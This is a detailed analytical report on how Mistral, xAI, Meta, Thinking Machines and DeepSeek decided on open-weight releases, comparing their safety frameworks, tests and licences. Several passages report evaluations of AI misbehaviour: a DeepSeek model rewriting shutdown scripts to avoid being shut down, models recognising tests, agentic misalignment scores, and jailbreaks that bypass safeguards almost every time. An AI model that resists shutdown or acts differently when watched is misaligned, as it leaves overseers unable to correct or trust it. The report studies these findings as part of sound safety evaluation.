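In 2026 Mistral also published a small open-weight filter, described in *Introducing Shieldstral*, that classifies text and images as safe or unsafe. It should help honest deployers, but like Meta's Llama Guard, it is optional.

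In May 2025 the security company Enkrypt AI reported that two Mistral models it had tested, Pixtral-Large and Pixtral-12b, were 60 times more prone to produce child sexual exploitation material than comparable models such as OpenAI's. Euronews' *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation* (2025) adds that the models gave advice on making the nerve agent VX last longer in the environment. Mistral replied that it had a zero-tolerance policy on child safety and would examine the findings.

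Enkrypt sells AI security, so it had a commercial interest in finding problems, and a very low rate in the comparison models can produce a ratio of 60. Even so, the result suggests that Mistral's safety training was weak compared with its competitors'. It doesn't show whether Mistral had run similar tests or how the company would have responded to a bad score.

### Mistral Large 4: a test with a fixed end date

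Mistral disclosed more about Large 4, a model with one trillion parameters. On 6 October 2026 it opened a hosted preview and promised to publish the weights by the end of the month. It said that until then, cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities would red-team a version with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities".

This was a sensible way to test an open-weight model, since attackers can remove its refusals. But Mistral announced the release date before testing was over, and named no result that would change that date. It published the weights as scheduled on 29 October.

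The published weights also differed from the preview because Mistral had spent three more weeks on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that the model's score on a test of coding in a terminal rose from 28% to 41%. Partners who examined the model early in October therefore tested a noticeably weaker version. They may have received newer versions as the training went on, but Mistral gave no dates for their tests.

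The reported feedback was mostly about usefulness. Stanciuc writes that early testers, whom Mistral described only as governments and enterprises, wanted more control over how long the model reasons, and that Mistral added two settings. In its release announcement, Mistral said it had worked with security vendors to test how well the model reproduced and patched software flaws, and quoted a favourable assessment by the consultancy Booz Allen.

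Mistral did publish a safety result, reporting that the final model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests drawn from three public test sets, up from about 95% for the preview. Its figures for other open models were 94% for Kimi K3, 87% for GLM-5.3, 84% for Gemma 4 31B and 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Anyone can repeat this test on the published weights, but it measures only refusals.

Large 4's abilities are a better guide to what a determined attacker could do with it. The preview solved 93% of Cybench, a set of 40 problems from security competitions. The released version scored 79% on a test of finding, reproducing and patching real software flaws. Mistral makes a good argument that defenders need these skills. It points out that several closed models score near zero on such tasks because they refuse them, and that proving a flaw is real is often the first step in fixing it. But attackers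 also need to prove that a flaw is real.

Mistral could also have made a marginal-risk argument. On the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, which covers the same kinds of task, Large 4 scored 51%, while the open-weight models MiMo-V2.6-Pro and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 56% and 57%. Large 4 probably gave attackers little they couldn't already download, at least in this area. Mistral presented the scores as a selling point and did not use them to explain why release was safe.

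In *Mistral Large 4*, Cornelißen (2026) describes the model's licence as an adapted MIT licence that lets people use the model unless they sell model hosting. The licence therefore restricts competitors more than dangerous users. Cornelißen also notes that a detailed technical report was still to come, so outsiders had to judge the model without it on release day.

Mistral widened access in steps, as it had announced, offering a preview 23 days before it released the weights. It is not possible to tell whether it completed the promised red-teaming, or whether any finding could have stopped the release.

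### xAI's framework and the Grok weights

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published the weights of its first model, Grok-1, in March 2024. This was two months before the Seoul summit, so there was no Seoul promise to apply. The company issued a draft risk framework in February 2025 and the current version on 20 August. Within four days it had published the weights of Grok 2.5, a model with 268 billion parameters that had been its best the year before.

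The framework came first, but xAI worded it so loosely that it would be difficult to breach. METR quotes it as describing thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize". The Future of Life Institute quotes a passage saying that the benefits of deployment "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". xAI also doesn't specify who makes the decision.

The two organisations read the framework differently. METR counts xAI among nine companies whose policies include conditions for halting deployment, but not among those that state when they will run their tests. The Institute found no procedure that connects a crossed threshold to a deployment decision. The Institute's reading seems closer to the framework's wording, which allows xAI to use a threshold but does not require it to.

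Many of xAI's safeguards, such as revoking accounts, monitoring the chatbot on X and temporarily shutting systems down, work only for hosted models, so they could not prevent misuse of the Grok 2.5 weights.

Grok 2.5 was probably not very dangerous. Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* reported that Chinese models such as Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 were already the leading open models. xAI could have argued that Grok 2.5 was below the frontier or added little risk. But Musk's announcement, as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*, mentions only the model's age and the planned release of Grok 3. We cannot tell whether xAI applied its framework to Grok 2.5, as much because of the framework's wording as because there is no report.

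As with Mistral, the criticism of the licence was about competition. Beebom called the licence restrictive and non-commercial, and an engineer quoted by Deccan Chronicle complained of "anti-competitive terms".

### Musk's promises to open older models

Musk's public promises have concerned dates, not safety tests:

| Model | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | Earlier in August 2025, Musk said xAI would open it | xAI published the Grok 2.5 weights by 24 August 2025 |
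| Grok 3 | In August 2025, Musk said xAI would open it "in about 6 months" | xAI had not published the weights about a year later |

Alomar's *Grok 3 will be out in six months, says Elon Musk* (2025) reported the second promise on 24 August, which put the release around late February 2026. On 8 February, someone on X asked Musk about open-sourcing Grok 3, and he answered "Yes". TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) described this answer as fulfilling the pledge, but Musk had only repeated the pledge. The evidence that xAI then missed the date is 0dev's *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, a summary of a Reddit discussion from about a year after the promise.

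xAI appears to follow a rule of thumb, which is to open a model once its successor has settled in. Such a rule may reduce risk by accident, since rivals have often overtaken an old model by the time its weights appear. But it compares the model with xAI's own newer products and not with what people can already download. If xAI were well ahead of other open developers, even its previous model could add substantial risk.

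The missed date is not evidence of caution either. Musk attached no safety condition to his promise, and no test or finding accompanied the delay. xAI may have had safety concerns about Grok 3, but it may equally have wanted to protect a commercial product or had other priorities.

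## Meta's Muse models in 2026: closed, then opened

Musk's promise to open Grok 3 had a rough date but no safety condition. Meta had both for its new Muse models in 2026. In August it promised to publish the weights of a strong model it had just launched as a hosted service, and its safety framework contained rules for open-weight releases. Meta published the weights in October and announced that the model had met its thresholds.

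### From Meta's apps to public weights

| Date in 2026 | Model | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Mainly Meta's own AI assistant |
| 3 June (date of safety report) | Muse Spark Contemplating | Meta's AI assistant |
| 9 July (date of safety report) | Muse Spark 1.1 | The assistant and an API for outside developers |
| About 5 August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed weights |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion parameters | Public weights |
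| 15 October | Muse Spark Open, a version of Spark 1.2 with 816 billion parameters | Public weights |

Muse Spark, the first model from Meta's Superintelligence Labs, broke with the open Llama series. Fortune (2026) described it at launch as "at least for the moment, primarily an in-house tool". But chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the same day that the Muse family would include open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

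On 10 August Meta published Glimmer and promised to open Spark 1.2 "in the next few weeks" (Ars Technica, *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot*, 2026). Meta had launched Spark 1.2 with closed weights five days earlier (Patience, *Meta Reopens Its Models*, 2026).

Meta took 66 days to keep the promise, somewhat longer than "a few weeks" suggests. It gave the open version extra safety training, but it also prepared the model to run on Apple desktops and on chips from several manufacturers. Meta didn't say in its release post which work took the time, so the delay is weak evidence of caution.

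Meta did not open its newer model, Muse Spark 1.3, which its developer site offers as a hosted service. According to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by Meta engineers, Spark Open and Spark 1.3 share a base model and so differ only in their later training. Meta therefore did more than give away an obsolete product, which is arguably all xAI did with Grok 2.5.

### What the framework requires

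Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April, replaced the company's 2025 framework. It covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and, for the first time, loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, change, contain or shut down an AI system. Meta rates a model before adding safeguards, then decides whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough:

| Risk level | Meaning | What Meta would do |
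|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | The model could not substantially contribute to a catastrophic threat scenario | Deploy it |
| High | Deploying the model could substantially contribute to one | Deploy it only if tested safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Critical | Merely continuing development could contribute substantially, or deployment could uniquely enable a scenario and Meta can't reduce the risk in that setting | Continue only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |

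More models should reach the high level under this wording than under the 2025 wording, but a high rating is now less restrictive. According to the framework's change log, the instruction for high-risk models changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". This is partly a change of emphasis, because the 2025 version already let Meta release such a model after reducing the risk to moderate.

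In Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the company says its standards apply to open, API and closed deployments alike. The framework adds several requirements for open weights:

- Meta must train the model further in the dangerous subject, to estimate the most that somebody else could get out of it.
- Its cybersecurity tests must include fine-tuned versions of the model.
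- When it checks safeguards, it must consider attackers who can change the model's behaviour through more training.
- If it opens a model that was previously closed, it must promptly update the safety report.

As written, this standard is strict. If Meta releases a high-risk model for download, the model's refusals should count as a safeguard only to the extent that they survive retraining. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss was similar, but Meta made its standard part of a standing policy.

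The framework also includes some numbers, which the 2025 version did not. For example, Meta says a model above the moderate level should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a set of questions related to biological weapons, and at least 40% of the time under a standard range of attacks.

For cybersecurity, Meta starts with simple hacking exercises, each against a single target with few defences. If the model solves 75% of the exercises in any category within ten attempts, Meta provisionally rates it high and cannot deploy it in that setting until Meta has run harder tests. A complete break-in to a realistic company network that sets off no alarms, for example, would confirm the rating.

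Some of these tests are hard enough that models can fail them. Meta measured BioTIER refusal rates of 75.4% for GPT-5.4 and 59.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, both below its 80% threshold. However, Meta calls the 80% threshold illustrative and may change it. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk makes the final decision, so people inside the company judge whether the evidence is good enough.

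### Why Muse Spark needed safeguards

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rated the first Spark high for chemical and biological risk before safeguards, because the company couldn't rule out that a public release would materially help an attacker. It rated cybersecurity and loss-of-control risks moderate or lower. It rated the overall risk of using the model in Meta's assistant, with safeguards in place, moderate or lower.

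Meta used three main safeguards for chemical and biological risk: refusals, systems to detect and deter people who persistently seek dangerous help, and longer-term monitoring of users' behaviour. The last two work only while Meta hosts the model. Even the 98% refusal rate Meta reported on BioTIER was for the deployed system, not the model alone.

The high rating was therefore a good reason to keep the weights private in April. Meta also had commercial reasons, since it wanted to build a more capable assistant on Muse, as Fortune (2026) later reported.

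The framework was hardly an advance commitment for this first launch, because Meta published it at the same time as the model. One of its illustrative limits is a score of no more than 50% on Agentic Misalignment, which tests whether a model acts against its operators' wishes in staged situations, for instance to avoid being replaced. Muse Spark scored 47.7%. No evidence shows that Meta chose the limit to fit this score, but it probably knew roughly how Spark performed by then. By October the framework had been public for six months, so it was a much better test of Meta's behaviour.

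Meta dated the safety report 28 April, almost three weeks after the launch, but had described the main findings on 8 April. The dated copy may be a revision. The report includes some unflattering results. For example, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Spark recognised when it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined. Meta found that this affected behaviour in three of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or the launch decision.

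Meta tested a later version, Contemplating, and concluded in June that the existing safeguards were adequate for release within its assistant (Meta, 2026). A month later, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) kept the high rating for chemical and biological risk and added that the company could no longer rule out a high rating for cybersecurity.

Spark 1.1 solved 92.9% of the Cybench hacking exercises on the first attempt, up from 65.4% for the first Spark. On harder tests, it scored only 0.5% on a set of simulated attacks and 0.8% on exploiting software flaws. To be cautious, Meta still treated the model as if it had reached the high level. It then added safeguards designed for the API and concluded that the remaining risk was moderate or lower.

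### Muse Glimmer and ratings by inference

Glimmer is a much smaller model that Meta distilled from Muse Spark, training it partly to reproduce what the larger model does. It runs on a good home computer. A copy of Meta's model card survives in *Optime 30B*, a page by the Hugging Face user arpecious. According to this copy, Glimmer is not "Frontier AI" under the framework because it is generally less capable than Spark, but Meta rated it anyway "as a matter of prudence".

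The exclusion looks correct. The framework covers models likely to be more capable than existing ones in a dangerous area, or at least as advanced as a model Meta has already found dangerous without safeguards. It also covers any model that took at least 10^26 operations to train. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per word fragment, a model of Glimmer's size would have to be trained on more than 500 trillion fragments to reach that figure, which is implausible.

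Meta tested Glimmer directly for chemical and biological risk. The table compares its scores, in per cent, with those of the first Muse Spark and two open-weight models from other companies.

| Test | Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark | Gemma 4 31B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology (MBCT) | 41.5 | 54.4 | 50.6 | 58.9 |
| Human pathogens (HPCT) | 52.3 | 55.7 | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| Virology (VCT) | 37.0 | 49.7 | 43.5 | 48.0 |
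| Knowledge related to biological weapons (WMDP) | 86.5 | 88.4 | 85.9 | 89.1 |
| Knowledge related to chemical weapons (WMDP) | 75.2 | 85.6 | 80.5 | 84.2 |
| Errors in lab protocols (ProtocolQA) | 80.2 | 87.3 | 75.8 | 81.9 |

Glimmer scored below Spark on all six tests. Two of the gaps are only two to three points, which is close to the variation in Meta's measurements, since its scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro changed by up to 2.3 points between April and July. The other four gaps are large enough to support Meta's claim that Glimmer is weaker in this area. Meta tested Glimmer on the particular obstacles that stop real attackers, and rated it moderate or lower on those too.

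By contrast, Meta marked the cybersecurity and loss-of-control ratings as "inferred". It reasoned that Glimmer is "broadly weaker" than the first Spark, which was rated moderate or lower in both areas, so Glimmer must be at that level too.

This is reasonable for cybersecurity, but not conclusive. A model can be weaker overall and still be good at hacking, and Meta built Glimmer specifically to use tools and complete long tasks. Meta had also rated Spark for use inside its own assistant, where the company could watch for misuse. For open weights, the framework calls for tests of fine-tuned versions, which a rating from a closed deployment can't replace. Meta could easily have checked by running Cybench, but the card gives no hacking score.

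The inference is shakier for loss of control, which depends partly on how a model tends to behave, not just on what it can do. A weaker model can behave worse than a stronger one. In Meta's own results, the Agentic Misalignment score fell from 47.7% for the first Spark to 1.1% for the more capable Spark 1.1. Glimmer's being less capable than Spark is therefore little help in predicting its score on that test. In Meta's defence, its limit applies only to models with certain abilities, such as reliably completing software tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The card doesn't specify whether Glimmer reached that level.

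The framework did not cover Glimmer, so the model's release isn't evidence that Meta either applied or ignored its thresholds. Meta did more than it had promised in chemistry and biology, and relied on an assumption in other areas.

### Muse Spark Open without hosted safeguards

Spark 1.2 posed a harder problem. Meta had concluded in July that Spark 1.1 needed safeguards, and many of them depended on hosting:

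| Safeguard | Hosted Spark 1.1 | Downloaded Spark Open |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | Yes | Yes, with extra training, but users can try to remove them |
| Filters around the model | Yes | Only if the user adds them |
| Detection of persistent misuse | Yes | No |
| Monitoring of long-term patterns of use | Yes | No |

Meta responded by giving the model more safety training, which PyTorch says was meant to make it "more robust against misuse as a standalone model without system guardrails". Meta therefore published different weights from the ones it had been hosting, which shows that it treated the open release as a separate problem.

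Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the company evaluated the model for the most severe risks and that it "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". The post gives no scores and no rating before safeguards, but refers readers to the model card for detailed results. Meta promises a full evaluation report "soon".

The July report, which tested Spark 1.1 with and without filters, is the best published guide to how Spark Open behaves without them. Meta lists a 97.7% refusal rate on BioTIER under the name it uses for the model without system guardrails. This is far above the 80% bar, and Spark Open has had further safety training. However, the figure describes the model as Meta trained it, and anyone who downloads Spark Open can retrain it before using it.

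Meta also tested a version of Spark 1.1 without refusal training, to see what the model could do when it didn't refuse requests. Before an open release, Meta's framework also requires testing the model after further training in the dangerous subject, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. None of the three versions of Spark 1.1 described in the July report had this further training, but Meta was then preparing to offer the model through an API, not as a download.

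If Spark 1.2 was at least as capable as Spark 1.1, as seems likely, Meta needed some reason to think that the downloadable version was no longer high-risk. There are several possibilities:

- **Better tests:** further work may have shown that even a retrained model was below the high level. This is more plausible for cybersecurity, where Meta had only been unable to rule out a high rating, than for biology, where it had kept the rating in July.
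- **Durable refusals:** Meta may have found that its extra training survives attempts to remove it. This would be a notable advance on the defences that Casper and colleagues reviewed.
- **Practical barriers:** the framework lets Meta consider an attacker's costs and access to computing power, materials and laboratories. Retraining 816 billion parameters takes far more hardware than running them.
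- **Different criteria:** the October post refers to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", not the Advanced AI Scaling Framework of April. This may be only a new name, or Meta may have changed the thresholds too.

The announcement doesn't show which explanation is right. Practical barriers probably matter to some extent, but Meta was also lowering them. It advertised that the model runs on two Apple desktop computers, and on the day of the release its engineers updated TorchTitan, a free training tool, to support fine-tuning the model. Most people will use this for legitimate work, but an attacker can use it too, so a realistic safety test has to include fine-tuning.

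Meta could instead have argued that Spark Open added little to what people could already download. Kimi K3 beat the first Spark on three of the six tests in the table above and lost on the other three. In April, Meta had also found that one unnamed open model roughly matched Spark on the obstacles real attackers face. The open model scored higher on biological threats, lower on chemical ones and the same on carrying out an operation.

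This argument is hard to make under the April framework, though. The framework's baseline is what would be possible with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI", so rivals' open models don't raise it, although they would under a marginal-risk test. Meta did compare Glimmer with larger open models to support its release, but Glimmer was outside the framework.

The announcement alone doesn't show whether Meta applied its thresholds to Spark Open, so the verdict is *cannot be told*. It would change to *shown applied* if Meta documented that it had tested a version with further training in the dangerous subjects, using criteria it had published before the release, and stated which result would have kept the weights private.

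The framework requires a full report only "in a timely manner". People could download Spark Open before the report was available, so even a highly critical review would have come too late to stop the release.

### Two licences

Meta released Glimmer under Apache 2.0. The model card lists uses "prohibited by the Apache 2.0 License terms" as out of scope, but that licence, unlike Meta's Llama policies, has no list of forbidden uses. Meta thus gave up the contractual ban on harmful uses for its small model, as Google had done with Gemma 4.

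Spark Open has its own license, the Muse Model License. Meta says it has "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free". The word "many" implies that some businesses need a separate agreement, much as the largest companies did with Llama. In its summary, Meta presents the limits as commercial and mentions no safety condition.

At least one modified copy, Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, which is compressed for smaller machines, still lists the Muse licence on its page. The listing doesn't show whether anybody checks how people use the copy.

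### A board to oversee releases

Alongside Glimmer, Zuckerberg published a long essay, "The Future is for Everyone". According to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*, he argues that advanced AI should be widely distributed, not controlled by a small group of companies or governments. Patience reports that the announcements also included an independent board structure to govern model releases.

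Under the April framework, two executives decide whether a model is safe enough, and the company's directors only provide general oversight. This is a weakness because the executives work for the company that wants to release the model. An independent board could fix this if it had the power to stop a release and its criteria were published beforehand.

In October, Meta cited its framework to justify releasing Spark Open. It did not mention the board, any criteria the board had set or any approval the board had given. The plan therefore can't count as a release criterion for Spark Open, and nothing in the announcement suggests that anyone outside Meta's management had a chance to reject the release.

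## Thinking Machines and DeepSeek: written conditions for releasing weights

Meta published its framework six months before it opened Muse Spark, whereas Thinking Machines and DeepSeek released capable open-weight models first and wrote down their conditions later. Thinking Machines published its post *A Safe Path to Open Weights* on 31 July 2026, after releasing Inkling, and DeepSeek published a policy on 3 December. The post sets out principles, while DeepSeek's policy sorts models into tiers with different requirements, so outsiders may eventually be able to tell whether the company has kept to it.

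### Thinking Machines' two questions

Thinking Machines bases the decision to release weights on two questions. One is whether the model is safe. To answer it, a developer has to test which harmful tasks the model can complete, how accessible it is, and what happens if someone removes its guardrails.

The other is whether the ecosystem is ready, meaning whether the people who would face misuse of the model can defend themselves. For example, organisations have to patch their systems early or catch attacks in progress, and researchers have to find ways for AI models to strengthen defences at scale. A model that is too risky to release today may therefore be safe enough in a year, because defenders have had time to prepare.

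That is a better reason to relax a condition than a competitor's release of an equally dangerous model, which makes the public no safer.

The difficulty, as Thinking Machines acknowledges, is that defenders need capable models in order to prepare, but wider access also helps attackers. It proposes widening access in stages, which can include:

- early use of a hosted version by defenders, so that they can find and patch weaknesses, as Anthropic arranged for a small group of trusted organisations with Claude Mythos Preview
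- fine-tuning by vetted defenders, for instance to build filters that detect misuse
- study of the model's internal workings by vetted safety researchers
- monitored use by the public, which shows the developer what kinds of misuse appear
- publication of the weights

The process can end without publication, because at each step Thinking Machines would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. OpenAI took a different view in 2019, when it said it was publishing GPT-2 partly to complete a full staged release.

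Thinking Machines runs a hosted fine-tuning service, Tinker, so recommending such services as a stage in releasing a model also suits its business. The argument is still reasonable, because although fine-tuning lets users do more harm with a model than ordinary access does, the host can monitor them and cut them off.

Thinking Machines has not specified what evidence would justify moving to the next stage, how uncertainty should affect the decision, what would pause the process, or how to measure whether the ecosystem is ready. It left these questions, the hardest ones, for a later document. Without those details, it could call almost any model ready for release, and nobody could show that it had broken its own rules.

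### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines released two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Neither was among the most capable models, so the company mainly asked whether their weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether their handling of images and audio, their accessibility, or the ease of customising them would make a harmful capability easier to use. This was useful because comparing test scores doesn't capture these practical differences.

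| Type of test | What Thinking Machines arranged | Result it reported |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Tests of weapons and cyber knowledge and its practical use, broader misuse, and harmful prompts paired with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages | In line with other open-weight models |
| External, before release | Scale AI tested general misuse; Handshake AI, conversations with vulnerable users; FAR.AI, weapons and cyber; Apollo Research, loss of control | No meaningful increase in real-world risk, or safeguards not meaningfully weaker than those of existing open models |
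| Hostile fine-tuning | Versions trained to comply with harmful requests, then tested on weapons and cyber tasks | No new help with these tasks, and comparable to existing open models |

These are the right kinds of test for open weights, and four outside organisations took part before the release. But the post gives no scores and does not name the open models used for comparison. It also reports the testers' findings in the company's own words.

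Thinking Machines' fine-tuning study was probably less demanding than OpenAI's. The company says it elicited "worst-case capabilities", but the versions it describes were trained to comply, not to become better at biology or hacking. OpenAI did both with gpt-oss. Testing a version that has only stopped refusing shows the model's existing capabilities, and a determined attacker could train it to do more.

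### Did Inkling follow the recommended stages?

As far as the post shows, the release only partly followed the recommended stages. The four testing organisations had early access, which resembles the stage for vetted researchers. Thinking Machines doesn't describe a period when defenders used Inkling to prepare, or when the public used a monitored version, before the weights came out. It may have done either without mentioning it.

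On the readiness of the ecosystem, it argued that defenders were "already contending with models at or above this level". This is another marginal-risk argument. Defenders could be contending with such models and losing, in which case the ecosystem isn't ready for Inkling or for existing models.

Thinking Machines could fairly reply that stages give defenders time to prepare for new capabilities, and that Inkling had no new capabilities. Its post also presents the stages as options, so skipping some of them did not contradict the post. Inkling's tests are evidence that the company took care, but not that it applied the post's conditions, because those came later.

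Thinking Machines' next strong model will be a better test, since the company expects to change its approach as its models near the frontier. It is also researching whether developers can remove dangerous knowledge without making a model less useful overall. It suggests that much of biology depends on specific findings that a model learns from particular documents, which a developer could filter out before training. A model that reasons well might work out the missing facts anyway, so the company treats this as an open question. If filtering worked, a developer with a worrying test result could publish a safer model instead of withholding the weights.

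### DeepSeek's record before its policy

DeepSeek had been publishing weights for about three years before it published conditions for doing so. The MIT AI Agent Index's entry *DeepSeek-V3*, on a model the company announced in December 2024, lists its safety policies as "Unknown". In a later document explaining how its models work, DeepSeek described itself as "adhering to an open-source approach". Chow's *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* reports a disclosure in which the company warned of abuse and said it "has always prioritised AI security". None of this was a release criterion, because none of it specified a test result that would have kept a model private.

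DeepSeek was fairly candid about its R1 reasoning model, but only after people had been downloading it for eight months. It released R1 in January 2025 and published a paper about it in *Nature* that September. The paper included a safety report, in which DeepSeek rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. In a supplement quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the company also volunteered that some web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

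V3.2 followed on 1 December 2025 and V4 on 24 April 2026, according to Nankezhou's *Quality Check Report on DeepSeek's Output*, which takes the dates from DeepSeek's transparency page. In May 2026, *Security Stress Test*, by Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine for FAR.AI, reported that V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request but that low-skill attackers could bypass its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time. If a leading open model's safeguards are this weak, it is not much of an achievement for Inkling's safeguards to test as no weaker than those of existing models.

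According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, an outside report, DeepSeek's cyber, biological and chemical risk scores rose early in the year it covers and then fell, which suggests some improvement.

DeepSeek released an updated model on 13 August 2026. *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*, a news report on the launch, describes the model as mixed on general benchmarks but strong at finding security flaws. DeepSeek then commissioned an outside safety assessment. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in late November, compared the model with its April predecessor, two Chinese open-weight models (GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3) and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol.

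DeepSeek paid for the assessment but agreed the fee in advance and had no right to review, revise or veto the findings. These are better terms than METR had for its review of gpt-oss, when OpenAI had to approve METR's post. But Concordia AI isn't a complete outsider, because it also co-wrote the risk framework that DeepSeek cited in its policy a week later.

Concordia AI found that the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight models in all five areas it tested. The model could help users find and exploit software flaws but couldn't complete an attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some tests and might help with laboratory troubleshooting.

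The model's behaviour was more worrying than its abilities, and depended heavily on the filters, or guardrails, around it. It rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails, and in 12% with them. Determined attempts to bypass its safeguards lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails recovered 18.2 to 47.3 points, but anyone who downloads the model can leave them off.

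Concordia AI advises caution about the shutdown result because the model often recognised that it was being tested and might behave differently, for better or worse, in real use. The assessment also used an API and did not retrain the weights, so it measured the model without its filters but not how harmful someone could make it by retraining it.

| Model | Released | Safety evidence published afterwards | Time between them |
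|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | January 2025 | DeepSeek's paper in *Nature* | About eight months |
| V4-Pro | 24 April 2026 | FAR.AI's test | 17 days |
| V4-Pro-0813 | 13 August 2026 | Concordia AI's assessment | About 15 weeks |

DeepSeek may have run internal tests before each release. But it had not published any release condition that these models could have failed, and the evidence in the table came too late to affect the release decisions.

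### What DeepSeek promised on 3 December

DeepSeek's 12-page document is a public summary of an internal policy. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) gives the fullest account of it. DeepSeek reaffirms that it will keep publishing weights, and it treats releasing weights and launching a hosted service as separate decisions. A model that passes for one does not automatically pass for the other (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026).

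The policy covers four areas of risk:

- cyberattacks, particularly on a large scale
- chemical and biological weapons, including help with designing, obtaining, spreading or using them
- harmful manipulation, such as deceiving large populations or swaying people who make important decisions
- loss of control, including models that copy or improve themselves, deceive people or seek power

The inclusion of manipulation is notable because OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025. According to 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, DeepSeek says it will ask three questions about each area: what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

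DeepSeek then assigns the model a tier by comparing it with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the world's leading models available only through a controlled service (the "frontier" in the table below). It sets the tier separately in each area, because a model with an unremarkable overall ranking could still be the best at hacking.

| Tier | Position in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
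|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the ordinary evaluation |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Complete a red-line analysis, apply safeguards and obtain the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier | As for L2, but the red-line analysis must also show a documented safety margin |

*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that all open-weight candidates, including those in L1, must be evaluated in the four areas without safeguards. This is the right starting point, but the published accounts of the policy don't mention hostile fine-tuning, which OpenAI used for gpt-oss and Meta's framework requires for open weights.

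For an L2 model, DeepSeek must prioritize safeguards that still work after release and consider a staged release. 程 doesn't report that DeepSeek must choose a staged release.

A red-line analysis is an assessment of how close the model comes to an outcome that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The company takes its red lines from version 2.0 of a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), there are five red lines across the four areas, and the analysis covers where people would use the model, where the threat comes from, and which capability makes the harm possible. Where people use the model is especially hard to limit when its weights are open, because they can run it almost anywhere.

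At L3, the remaining risk must be below the red line by a safety margin. DeepSeek must document the margin internally. ChinaTechNews reports that the company uses expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish the full analysis. If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

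The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. It can invite outside experts but doesn't have to. DeepSeek has promised to keep its evaluation team independent of the team that manages releases, but people who build and sell the models may sit on the committee that approves them.

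程 reports that DeepSeek's licence and acceptable-use terms are supposed to cover the harms in the policy. That promise is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's usual practice of releasing weights mainly under the MIT licence, which lists no forbidden uses. To keep the promise for downloaded models, DeepSeek would have to add its own terms.

### How the bar drifts upwards

DeepSeek's tiers depend on other models, so the same score can require different treatment at different times. Suppose a test scores a dangerous capability from 0 to 100, the best open-weight model scores 60, and the frontier is at 80.

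| Situation | Best open model | Frontier | Candidate | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 80 | 58 | L1 |
| At the start | 60 | 80 | 66 | L2 |
| At the start | 60 | 80 | 83 | L3 |
| DeepSeek has published the 66 | 66 | 80 | 65 | L1 |
| A rival has then published a 75 | 75 | 80 | 74 | L1 |
| Closed models have also improved | 75 | 90 | 83 | L2 |

At the start, a candidate scoring 65 would have needed a red-line analysis and the committee's approval, but it needs neither once DeepSeek publishes the model that scored 66. The threshold for L3 can also rise. A candidate scoring 83 is just as capable in the last row as in the third, but it no longer needs a documented safety margin, because other companies have built stronger closed models.

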